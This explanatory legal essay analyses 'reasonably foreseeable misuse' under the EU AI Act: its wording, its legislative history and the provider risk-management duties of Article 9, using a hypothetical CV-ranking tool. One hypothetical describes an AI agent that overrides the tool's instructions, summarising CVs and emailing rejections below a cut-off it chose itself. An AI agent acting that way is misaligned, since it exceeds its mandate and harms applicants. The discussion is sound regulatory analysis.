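# Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse and Risk Management in the EU AI Act

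## What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans nine practices, and most of its detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of these such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, systems that score exams, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, as recruitment is, or because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment.

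Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer, while the applicants are neither, even though a bad ranking hurts them first.

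None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Once they apply, a provider will have to manage the risks of both the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of its system. The idea that a maker must plan for some uses it never wanted comes from older product-safety law.

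### The wording of Article 3(13)

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose and that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", which can themselves be AI systems (amended text, *Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

That definition doesn't specify who the user is. For example, a hypothetical tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and its instructions require a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it. A busy recruiter who rejects the bottom half unread is misusing the tool. A manager in another department who uses the scores to decide whom to lay off is also misusing it. An applicant who stuffs a CV with keywords is a harder case, because the applicant never operates the tool and may not be "using" it at all.

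The definition covers any misuse that "may" result from foreseeable behaviour, even if the misuse is unlikely. Likelihood matters later, when the provider estimates the risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A provider that leaves a misuse off its list because it is rare has skipped that estimate, which is where rarity belongs.

The Act's main guidance on how much a provider must foresee is in *Recital 65*, in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer. A recital is a numbered passage in a law's preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. Under recital 65, the provider should cover uses outside the intended purpose that can reasonably be expected to result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This seems narrower than "reasonably foreseeable", since a provider with a research team and six months could foresee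 many uses that nobody would call readily predictable.

The recital also ties the exercise to "the specific characteristics and use of a particular AI system". The provider therefore does not have to imagine everything that anyone might do with software, but it cannot rely on a generic list of user errors copied from one product file to the next. The warehouse tool produces a tidy ranked list, and people under time pressure treat such lists as decisions. The provider can easily predict this from the tool's design and the setting in which recruiters work.

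### Who draws the line between use and misuse?

The provider determines the intended purpose, at least initially. Article 3(12) defines it as the use, including the context and conditions of use, that the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. The same act can therefore be ordinary use of one product and misuse of another. If the warehouse tool's instructions allowed automatic rejection, the busy recruiter would be using it properly, and the provider would be responsible for automatic rejection as part of the intended purpose.

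Sales material, like the manual, helps define a system's intended purpose. If the manual tells users to read each application but a brochure promises to clear a thousand overnight, the provider would struggle to argue that rejecting applications overnight without reading each one is misuse.

Providers write the documents that define a system's intended purpose, but if the system is high-risk anyway, they gain little by defining that purpose so narrowly that most real-world use falls outside it. Some uses then become misuses, and the provider must still address those that are reasonably foreseeable. Recital 65 also calls for the instructions to include known or foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, so a narrow purpose can mean a longer list of warnings.

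Under the same recital, however, dealing with foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system, although the recital encourages providers to consider such training where necessary and appropriate. There is no matching relief for the intended purpose. A provider that reclassifies a difficult use from intended purpose to foreseeable misuse can therefore cite the recital when a regulator asks why it did not retrain the model.

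Narrow drafting helps a provider much more at an earlier stage, when it works out whether its system is high-risk at all. That classification depends on the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define reasonably foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose, and *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), from the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor, concludes that misuse does not, in itself, form part of that purpose. For example, the provider of a general writing assistant might exclude recruitment from its intended purpose, yet some recruiters will still paste CVs into it. If the exclusion holds, that use does not make the assistant high-risk, and the compulsory risk management of Article 9 does not apply.

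The draft guidelines make it harder for a provider to exclude high-risk uses from a system's intended purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or the product's positioning promote it. The provider must describe limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its materials.

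Foreseeability now bears on both intended use and misuse, which creates some tension. The draft seems to treat a foreseeable high-risk use as intended if the provider's materials leave room for it, and as misuse if they convincingly exclude it. That is a sensible rule against sham exclusions, but a provider can still write an honest exclusion that it expects many customers to ignore. The guidelines are also a draft, which the Commission opened to comment until 23 July 2026 according to the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page on the European Commission's Service Desk, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

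### When one AI system misuses another

The closing words of Article 3(13), on interaction with other AI systems, matter more as companies hand tasks to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Suppose the warehouse tool's instructions call for complete CVs and a human reader, but the tool has an interface that lets other software use it. An employer tells an agent to fill forty vacancies. The agent finds the tool, summarises each CV to save money, submits the summaries for ranking, and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off it picked itself.

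Nobody at the employer decided to ignore those instructions, and quite possibly nobody read them. Yet the tool has operated outside its intended purpose because of its interaction with another AI system. If the provider published an interface for automated calls, it would find it hard to argue that such a call was unforeseeable.

It is unclear whether "reasonably foreseeable" in the definition modifies only "human behaviour" or also "interaction with other systems". If it modifies only the first, the provider would have to deal with any interaction with another system, however improbable. The better reading applies the limit to both, because the term being defined is reasonably foreseeable misuse. Recital 65 helps little, because it explains predictability only for human behaviour. Under the recital, providers should also consider risks from the interaction between a system and its environment,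 but there is no separate test for how predictable a call from another machine must be.

The boundary between systems also matters. According to WSGR Data Advisor's summary of the draft classification guidelines, several AI systems count as one for high-risk classification if they are part of a more complex system and each output influences decisions. The example given is an agent that feeds data to a decision-making system. A company that builds and sells an agent and a ranking tool as one hiring package could hardly treat the agent's calls as outside interference, because the package works through those calls. If a firm sells only the ranking tool, a customer's agent remains a separate system.

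### Misuse, malfunction and change of purpose

Misuse comes from how someone or something uses a system, even if the system works as designed. A malfunction is a fault in the system's own operation. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", though Article 3 uses the word to define "safety component" and "serious incident". It would be a malfunction if a software update scrambled the warehouse tool's rankings while recruiters followed every instruction, but misuse if a manager used sound rankings to decide redundancies.

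Misuse and failure can overlap. If a recruiter feeds scanned handwritten forms into a tool built for typed CVs, the tool may return nonsense, which is a failure caused by misuse. Providers gain nothing by arguing over which label applies, because Recital 65 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks in light of both the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A change of purpose is more consequential because it can change who the provider is. Article 25(1), as summarised in the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, transfers the provider's obligations to a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party in three circumstances. The first two are putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, and substantially modifying such a system so that it remains high-risk. The third, which is closest to misuse, is modifying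 the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employee who once pastes three CVs into the writing assistant has misused it, but an employer that builds its hiring process around the assistant has more plausibly modified its intended purpose. The employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with the obligations that follow. Neither definition sets the point at which repeated misuse becomes a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may do so.

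The original provider has a strong interest in the answer because, under Article 25(2) as amended in 2026, it stops being the provider of that specific system once someone else takes over the role. It must still cooperate with the new provider, which can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

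The position differs for a tool that was high-risk from the start. The manager who uses warehouse rankings for redundancies still seems to be misusing the tool, and the original provider has to plan for that if it was reasonably foreseeable. The manager has not turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Nor has the manager obviously made a "substantial modification", because Article 3(23) defines that as a change to the AI system itself, and the software is unchanged.

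### Does deliberate abuse count?

The examples so far have involved haste, convenience and inattention. The harder dispute is over deliberate misuse, such as a recruiter using the warehouse tool to filter out applicants from one ethnic group.

On a narrow reading, misuse means ordinary, predictable error. Recital 65 partly supports this reading, since people who plan abuse tend to hide it, and hidden plans are not "readily predictable". Part of the recital's remedy also fits the narrow reading, because it requires the provider to describe the circumstances of misuse in the instructions so that the deployer knows about them and takes them into account. Such a warning helps a careless recruiter but won't stop a malicious one, and may even show them how to abuse the system. Advocates of the narrow reading can add that the Act deals with hostile attacks separately, in the cybersecurity requirements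 of Article 15. They can also argue that abuse is the abuser's wrong, and that it would be unfair to make providers anticipate all of it because that duty would have no natural limit.

The broad reading relies on the wording of Article 3(13), which makes no exception for intentional misuse. "Human behaviour" includes deliberate behaviour, and in everyday English "misuse" covers deliberate misuse at least as easily as accidental misuse. The definition is already limited to what is reasonably foreseeable, and the text has no obvious basis for a second limit based on the user's state of mind. Recital 65 describes uses that the provider "should cover", which can be read as a minimum.

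The cybersecurity argument is also narrower than it seems. Article 15 fits the case of an intruder who breaks into a system, but the recruiter who discriminates has a valid login.

I think the narrow reading has a worse problem, which is that intent comes in degrees.

The recruiter who rejects half the pile unread knows what the instructions require and skips the reading to save time. If the definition excluded intentional misuse, it would exclude this shortcut, which is about the most predictable misuse there is. Article 3(13) offers no more support for excluding only malicious misuse than for excluding all intentional misuse.

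CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, is one of two texts from 2026 that are relevant to the dispute. It repeats the Act's definition almost word for word and adds two notes. Under Note 1, reasonably foreseeable human behaviour includes "the behaviour of all types of relevant users". Under Note 2, the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional".

Note 2 contradicts the view that only mistakes count. It is weaker evidence against the fallback position, because "intentional" may describe the hurried recruiter as well as the bigoted one. "Relevant" is also vague, and Note 1 alone does not settle whether someone with a stolen password is a relevant user. The notes also have no legal authority. They record how JTC 21, the technical committee that drafted the standard, understood the law in May 2026. The committee circulated the draft for comment and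 warned that it may change.

The other text is a law that already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced that day. The 2026 amending regulation added the ban to Article 5, and a new Article 5(1a) sets its limits.

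A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material. It can also break the ban with a system meant for something else, if two conditions are both met. First, the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to correct observed or reported misuse. An image generator for advertising agencies could therefore break the ban even if its provider never intended it to produce nude images.

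Recital 12 of the amending regulation shows that the legislators had deliberate misuse in mind. Under the recital, the adequacy of safeguards is judged in light of misuse that is known or reasonably foreseeable, "including reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures" by people who make no significant technical change to the system. Circumvention is deliberate almost by definition, as when someone rephrases a request five times until an image generator produces a nude image of a colleague. The recital also mentions deployers who misuse systems or get around their safeguards to generate such content, but accidental generation falls outside the prohibition on use.

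This reading of the term largely carries over to Article 9. Article 3 supplies its definitions "for the purposes of this Regulation", and Article 5(1a) uses the exact term defined there. It would be odd for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include deliberate abuse in Article 5 but exclude it in Article 9. Recital 12 concerns only one ban, legislators wrote it two years after the original Act, and a recital cannot enlarge a definition. However, the word "including" presents circumvention as one example of foreseeable misuse, and nothing in the wording of either article suggests that the term changes meaning between them.

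Articles 5(1a) and 9 require different levels of protection. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that reliably prevent specified kinds of output. Article 9 sets up a process for managing many different risks, some of which will remain after the provider has taken measures against them. Recital 12 lists refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, among the possible safeguards against banned material, whereas Recital 65 states that foreseeable misuse of a high-risk system should not require specific additional training. A provider of recruitment software therefore has to consider the risk of deliberate discrimination, but it is not expected to have the same safeguards as an image generator.

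Each kind of misuse also needs its own evidence that it was foreseeable. The amending regulation cites the widespread use of systems that generate intimate images without consent, so no provider of an image generator can plausibly claim that this misuse was unforeseeable. For a warehouse ranking tool, deliberate abuse has to be predictable from that tool, its users and its setting. If the tool lets recruiters filter by postcode or first language, discriminatory filtering is easy to predict, but an elaborate fraud that depends on three employees colluding and a forged database probably is not.

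The Commission's draft guidelines on how the new ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027. They may clarify the idea of foreseeable circumvention, though they concern Article 5, not Article 9. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of either article.

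## How did the wording come about?

The definition in Article 3(13) adapts one from product safety law that engineers had used for years. A typical misuse in that field is someone reaching past a machine's guard to clear a jam. The EU institutions then disagreed over how far the risk management duties in Article 9 should cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the final text includes elements of all their versions.

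### Misuse in product safety law

The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Its Annex I defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended in the instructions for use" that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees follow when they write about safety, has nearly the same definition but refers to use the supplier did not intend. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the guide's definition but replaces "supplier" with "manufacturer".

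The notes to the two ISO definitions differ more than the definitions themselves. Guide 51 includes the behaviour of all types of users, such as elderly people, children and people with disabilities. ISO 14971 mentions lay and professional users, and adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. JTC 21's draft standard for the AI Act has a pair of notes very similar to those in ISO 14971, so its line on intentional misuse probably comes from medical device standards.

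The Commission's 2021 proposal kept the structure of these definitions but changed their content. It replaced "readily predictable" with "reasonably foreseeable", though recital 65 of the final Act uses the older phrase. It defined misuse as use outside the intended purpose, not just use contrary to the manual. It also added "interaction with other systems" as a second source of misuse, which none of the three older definitions includes.

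A manufacturer should answer for misuse that its manual forbids because it controls the design. Suppose a press has a guard that slows the work, so operators tie it back. The manufacturer chose that guard and sells the same press to hundreds of workshops. It can fix the design for all of them, while each workshop can only tell its own staff to be careful. If a warning in the manual were enough to shift responsibility, manufacturers would have little reason to change the guard.

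The Machinery Directive therefore requires the manufacturer to determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, before identifying the hazards. The design must prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Where appropriate, the instructions must also warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur. The word "foreseeable" limits these duties, so the manufacturer does not have to guard against every possible misuse.

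Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". The product safety approach suits a surgical robot better than a CV-sorting tool. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, which makes several assumptions behind the older method doubtful.

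Manufacturers learn from accident records which misuses to expect. An operator who ties back a machine guard risks his own hand, which gives him some reason to stop, and an injury will usually produce an accident report. When a recruiter rejects half the applications unread, she risks nothing herself, and the applicants lose their interviews. This kind of harm leaves few records because each applicant sees only a polite refusal.

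The severity of discrimination is harder to grade than that of physical injury. Engineers can rank a crushed finger above a bruised one, but they have no comparable scale for an unfair rejection, and discrimination that nobody could spot in a single case may be obvious across ten thousand. The remedies are also weaker, because software can make a recruiter open every CV but can't make her read it in the way that a machine guard can physically block a hand.

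### The Commission's proposal and the Council's cut

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament later printed the wording beside its own amendments in the Official Journal, which makes the two easy to compare. Article 9(2) had four steps:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and foreseeable risks "associated with" the system
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse
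- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light in data gathered once the system is on the market
- (d) adopt suitable risk management measures

Misuse therefore entered one step later than in the Machinery Directive, at estimation, although step (a) was loose enough to include it.

The Commission also included misuse in the test for residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider has applied its measures. That risk had to be acceptable, provided that people used the system as intended "or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider had to tell the user about it.

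The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed its position (its "general approach") in December 2022. The resulting text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), repeats the Commission's definition of misuse unchanged but removes most of the passages where the definition had any effect, including point (b) of Article 9(2), which reads "[deleted]".

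The Council limited point (a) to the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that were most likely to arise from the system's intended purpose. This added fundamental rights to the first step, where the Commission had listed no protected interests, but it also excluded misuse, so point (a) did not make up for what point (b) had lost. A new sentence limited the whole process to risks that the provider could reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information.

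The Council dropped the misuse step and also removed misuse from the residual risk test and from Article 13's list of circumstances that the instructions must describe. Lawyers noticed this at the time. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) describes risks from foreseeable misuse as "excluded".

Some provisions relevant to misuse remained. Article 14(2) still required human oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks from foreseeable misuse, and was the only high-risk requirement in which the Council kept the term. The provider also still had to evaluate risks found in post-market data, which could include risks from misuse that had actually happened. Article 9(4)(c) still required the provider to inform users about the risks in point (b), although that point no longer existed.

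In a covering note, the Council of the EU explains that it adjusted many of the high-risk requirements to make them "more technically feasible and less burdensome for stakeholders to comply with". Its examples are data quality and the technical documentation of small companies, and it gives no separate reason for removing misuse. The removal could reflect a wish to reduce the burden on providers or a view that deployers should answer for misuse, and the note doesn't show which.

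### Parliament's amendments

The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, also deleted point (b), but with the opposite effect to the Council's deletion. Parliament moved the contents of (b) into (a), so that the provider would identify, estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse in one step. This was closer to the Machinery Directive, because the provider would consider misuse from the start.

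Parliament kept misuse in the residual risk test and added it in places where the Commission had not. Its text would have required testing thresholds to suit the intended purpose "or reasonably foreseeable misuse", and data sets to reflect the setting of foreseeable misuses where those misuses required it. Its Article 8 would have required foreseeable misuse to be considered in meeting all the high-risk requirements. None of these three additions reached the final Act.

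Parliament added the words "including other AI systems" to Article 3(13) through its Amendment 176. The Commission's text already covered interaction with "other systems", which can be read to include AI, so the addition may only have made that explicit. The Official Journal prints the amendments without explanations, so any account of what Parliament had in mind, such as AI agents, is guesswork.

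The second part of the same amendment failed. Parliament wanted to judge misuse against the intended purpose "as indicated in instructions for use established by the provider", which is close to the test in the Machinery Directive. But it did not change the definition of intended purpose, which also takes into account sales material and technical documentation. The two definitions would have conflicted if a brochure promised something that the manual ruled out.

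Parliament also added the Act's definition of risk, a term the Commission had left undefined. Guide 51 defines risk in almost the same words, so this definition too came from product safety.

Parliament also changed step (d). The Commission and the Council had both asked for "suitable" measures without saying which risks the measures had to address. Parliament asked for "appropriate and targeted" measures designed to address the risks identified under "points a and b". But Parliament had deleted point (b), so its text referred to a point it no longer contained.

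### What came out of the trilogue

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the final text in trilogues, the three-way negotiations that end most EU lawmaking. They reached a political deal in December 2023, but the drafting of Article 9 was well advanced by then. A note from the Council of the EU from autumn 2023 lists Articles 8 to 12 among the provisions "provisionally agreed", which officials had worked through in technical meetings since the trilogue of 18 July. Another Council note shows the remaining articles ready for confirmation or decision at the fifth trilogue on 6 December.

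*AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a late draft published by the law firm Schönherr, shows the result most clearly. It labels many of its provisions by origin, for example "EP Mandate" for Parliament's position. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the final wording of Article 9. In the table, the paragraph on residual risk is Article 9(4) in the first three texts and Article 9(5) in the Act.

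| Text | Definition in Article 3(13) | Steps in Article 9(2) | Residual risk tied to misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems" | (a) identify and analyse known and foreseeable risks; (b) estimate and evaluate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse; (c) evaluate risks found in post-market data; (d) adopt "suitable" measures | Yes |
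| Council, December 2022 | Same as the Commission | (a) identify and analyse the risks most likely to occur in view of the intended purpose; (b) deleted; (c) and (d) same as the Commission | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Adds "as indicated in instructions for use established by the provider" and "including other AI systems" | (a) identify, estimate and evaluate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse; (b) deleted; (c) evaluate emerging significant risks found in post-market data; (d) adopt measures for risks under "points a and b" | Yes |
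| Final Act, 2024 | Commission's wording plus "including other AI systems" | (a) identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use; (b) and (c) essentially as the Commission had them; (d) adopt measures for risks under "point (a)" | No |

The negotiators gave each side something. They restored the Commission's step (b), so the provider must again estimate and evaluate misuse risks. In step (a) they combined Parliament's phrase about the risks a system "can pose" with the Council's limit to the intended purpose. They followed the Council in leaving misuse out of the residual risk test and kept its sentence on risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate, now Article 9(3). Parliament got misuse back into the instructions for use under Article 13, where Schönherr's copy has the label "EP Mandate". The definition has the same label, even though the negotiators struck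 Parliament's words about the instructions.

In step (d), the negotiators kept Parliament's "appropriate and targeted" measures but cut "points a and b" down to point (a) alone. None of the starting texts from the Commission, the Council and Parliament had this limit, so it arose in the negotiations, between June 2023 and 21 January 2024. If the technical meetings had already settled the wording when the Council listed Article 9 as provisionally agreed, it dates from the summer or autumn of 2023. The January draft gives its origin as "Auxiliary 1", a label it also uses for step (a) and the residual risk test, but this doesn't identify which institution wanted the change or why.

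The wording may have been an accident. Both the Council and Parliament had deleted point (b), so a working text may have left it out at some stage, and "point a" would have been the correct reference in that text. If the negotiators then put (b) back to settle the argument over misuse, they could easily have forgotten to change (d). The drafting was rough in places, and in January the paragraph on informing deployers still had half a sentence about point (b) in the middle.

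However, someone removed the stray half-sentence before the Act was published and left step (d) unchanged. This is only weak evidence that the wording of step (d) was deliberate, because a broken sentence is easier to notice than a wrong cross-reference in a sentence that reads smoothly. A deliberate choice is still plausible, since a Council that had wanted misuse out of Article 9 altogether might have accepted a duty to evaluate it more readily than a duty to act on it. The published texts don't show whether the wording was deliberate or a mistake.

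### The 2026 amendments

The legislators could have repaired the reference when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they left Articles 3(13), 9, 13 and 14 unchanged. The marked-up text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that they rewrote Article 3(14), on safety components, which directly follows the misuse definition, and inserted two new points after it.

The legislators explained that neighbouring change in recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), saying that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The regulation was meant for "targeted amendments" to address implementation problems, and nobody had yet had to apply Article 9, so leaving step (d) unchanged is poor evidence that the legislators were happy with it. They did know the term, because they used it in the new Article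 5 ban.

The regulation may still change how the misuse duty works for some products. Recital 5 provides for the Commission to limit specific requirements of the AI Act where product laws listed in Section A of Annex I already give equivalent protection. In principle that could include parts of Article 9, and some providers would then follow the older product rules on misuse instead. The protection must be equivalent for health, safety or fundamental rights, depending on the requirement, and a law written to prevent injuries will not easily meet that test where the harm is discrimination.

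## What must a provider do about foreseeable misuse?

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must set up a risk management system, apply it, document it and keep it up to date throughout the AI system's life. The Act doesn't fix how often the provider must reassess the risks, but a sensible provider would assess them while the design is still easy to change, again before sale, and whenever it learns something new about how customers behave. A small company can use simpler procedures under Article 17(2), as amended in 2026, but its AI system must be just as safe.

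The provider of the warehouse tool might expect two misuses. Some recruiters would reject everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications, and some managers would use the tool on existing staff to choose whom to make redundant.

### The four steps of Article 9(2)

In step (a), the provider identifies and analyses the risks of using the tool as intended. For example, the model might undervalue CVs with career gaps, which would hurt people who took time off to care for children, even if every recruiter followed the instructions.

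In step (b), which adds misuse, the provider estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, then evaluates whether that risk is tolerable. A provider can't estimate the risk of a misuse it hasn't thought of, so this step requires a list of misuses, although the Act doesn't mention one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into guiding questions, includes listing the foreseeable misuse scenarios in this step.

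AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, shows one way to estimate risk in its non-binding *Risk management guideline* (2025). The guideline scores probability from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies them, so the maximum score is 15. The provider decides in advance the highest score it will accept. In the guideline's example, a system that recommends employees for promotion could leak their personal data. That risk scores 12, above the provider's limit of 4, and access controls bring it down to 4.

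The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't require anyone to multiply them. Multiplying them has the drawback of giving an unlikely but serious harm (1 × 4) the same score as a probable but minor one (2 × 2).

Step (c) covers other risks found in data gathered after the system goes on sale. The warehouse tool's logs might show that some employers left most of the rejected applications unopened. AESIA recommends identifying, assessing and treating such risks in the same way as the others. A provider can also use this step to catch misuses it failed to foresee.

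Finally, in step (d), the provider adopts measures to deal with the risks identified under step (a).

### Which risks can the provider leave out?

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as limiting the provider's duty to risks it can mitigate by technical means. The paper also notes that deployers have few duties to ensure that a system performs well, mainly logging and monitoring. This matters particularly for AI agents, because the deployer chooses an agent's tools, permissions and operating environment.

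The provider of the warehouse tool can decide whether the tool accepts a list of current staff, though it can't stop an employer from choosing redundancies unfairly.

The exclusion is narrower than it looks, because technical information counts as a way of reducing risk. A clear warning will probably deter at least a few managers, so a provider can rarely show that nothing would help. The word "reasonably" lets the provider exclude more risks, for instance one whose only effective fix would cost more than the rest of the product. But the provider can't judge whether a risk qualifies until it has listed the misuses and looked for fixes, since otherwise it could avoid studying a risk by declaring it unmanageable.

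### Getting to an acceptable risk

Article 9(5) requires the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible, and then, where appropriate, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train them.

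The table applies this order to the warehouse tool, using AESIA's scale. All the figures are invented, including the acceptable limit of 4. A probability below 5% scores 1, from 5% to 30% scores 2, and above 30% scores 3. Severity starts at 3 for an unfairly rejected job application and at 4 for an unfairly lost job.

| Stage (invented figures) | Automatic rejection, probability × severity | Redundancy selection, probability × severity |
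|---|---|---|
| Before any measure | 40% of vacancies: 3 × 3 = 9 | 8% of employers: 2 × 4 = 8 |
| After design changes | 15% of vacancies: 2 × 3 = 6 | 2% of employers: 1 × 4 = 4 |
| After controls | 15% of vacancies: 2 × 2 = 4 | 1% of employers: 1 × 4 = 4 |
| After information and training | 10% of vacancies: 2 × 2 = 4 | 1% of employers: 1 × 4 = 4 |

The design changes remove the bulk-reject button and make recruiters open an application before they can reject it. The tool also accepts only applications to an open vacancy, so a manager can't simply upload a staff list. Some people get around these changes by opening and closing CVs without reading them, or by inventing a vacancy.

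The controls address the remaining risks. If a recruiter rejects someone within seconds of opening the CV, the tool holds the rejection email until a colleague has checked the decision. This reduces the harm from hasty rejections, though not their number, because some applicants are reconsidered before the job is filled. The tool also alerts the employer's HR department if every "applicant" for a vacancy already works there.

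The design changes alone bring the redundancy risk down to the limit of 4. AESIA's guide would let the provider stop there, but Article 9(5)(a) requires it to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, with no exemption for risks that already meet the provider's own limit. If the tool has 500 customers, 2% still means ten employers choosing whom to dismiss with software that nobody tested for that purpose. If a cheap design change would stop five of them, a score of 4 is a weak reason not to make it.

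Measures can also conflict, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how they interact. Hiding the numerical scores might discourage cut-offs, but it might also make the ranking harder for recruiters to interpret, and Article 13(1) requires that they be able to interpret it. The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of deployers. A shop owner who hires twice a year probably needs stronger default settings than a recruitment agency does.

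### Testing, vulnerable groups and other laws

The provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Article 9 doesn't expressly require tests under conditions of misuse. But one purpose of testing is to find the most appropriate risk management measures, and the provider can hardly know whether removing the bulk-reject button works unless it watches recruiters use the tool. It could give forty recruiters 200 CVs each and two hours to choose, then check how many of the CVs they read.

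Article 60 also allows testing in real-world conditions. According to AESIA's summary, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for any damage that participants suffer.

Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If the provider intends the tool only for adult applicants but a warehouse uses it for 17-year-old apprentices, Article 9(9) doesn't clearly apply. The provider would still have to evaluate the risk under step (b) if that misuse is reasonably foreseeable.

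Companies that already run risk management procedures under other EU laws can combine them with Article 9. A medical device manufacturer could keep one risk file instead of two, but would still have to do everything Article 9 requires. Separately, the Commission has a new power under Article 2(13) to limit requirements for some regulated products, which the European Parliament and the Council told it to use by 2 August 2027. The warehouse tool can't benefit from that power because it is high-risk through Annex III.

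### Does the provider have to act on misuse risks?

Read literally, Article 9(2) requires the provider to estimate how many managers will use the warehouse tool for redundancies and how much harm that will do, but does not require the provider to act on the result. Step (b) requires this evaluation, but step (d) requires measures only for risks identified under step (a), which covers intended use.

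The wording supports this reading, and a recital can't add a duty that the article leaves out. A company facing a fine can also fairly argue that the text should have made its duties clear. Step (b) still has a purpose under this reading, because the evaluation helps the provider write the instructions and plan human oversight under Articles 13 and 14.

Recital 65 supports the opposite reading. It describes a process in which the provider "implements mitigation measures" for risks in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also limits the measures providers must take against misuse, which would make little sense if they never had to take any.

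Article 9 itself also offers support. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 9(5)(a) covers risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which refers to paragraph 2 as a whole. A literal reader can fairly answer, on the grammar, that Article 9(5) only governs the measures in step (d), so the limit to step (a) still applies.

It leads to an odd result, though, because step (d) doesn't cover risks evaluated in step (c) either. If complaints showed that managers were using the tool for redundancies, the provider would have to evaluate the risk but could leave the tool as it is. The provider can include a risk found after launch in step (a) the next time it goes through the process, but only if the risk arises in intended use. This is hard to reconcile with a process meant to run throughout the system's life, or with the Act's aim of a high level of protection for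 health, safety and fundamental rights.

The gap matters less for automatic rejection, which mostly makes an existing risk worse. The tool may rank a good applicant too low even when recruiters use it properly, so the provider has already identified that hazard under step (a) and must adopt measures against it. If nobody reads the application, there is less chance of catching the mistake. The gap matters more for redundancy selection because it harms employees, who are not part of the intended use. A provider relying on the literal reading could try to leave that risk unaddressed.

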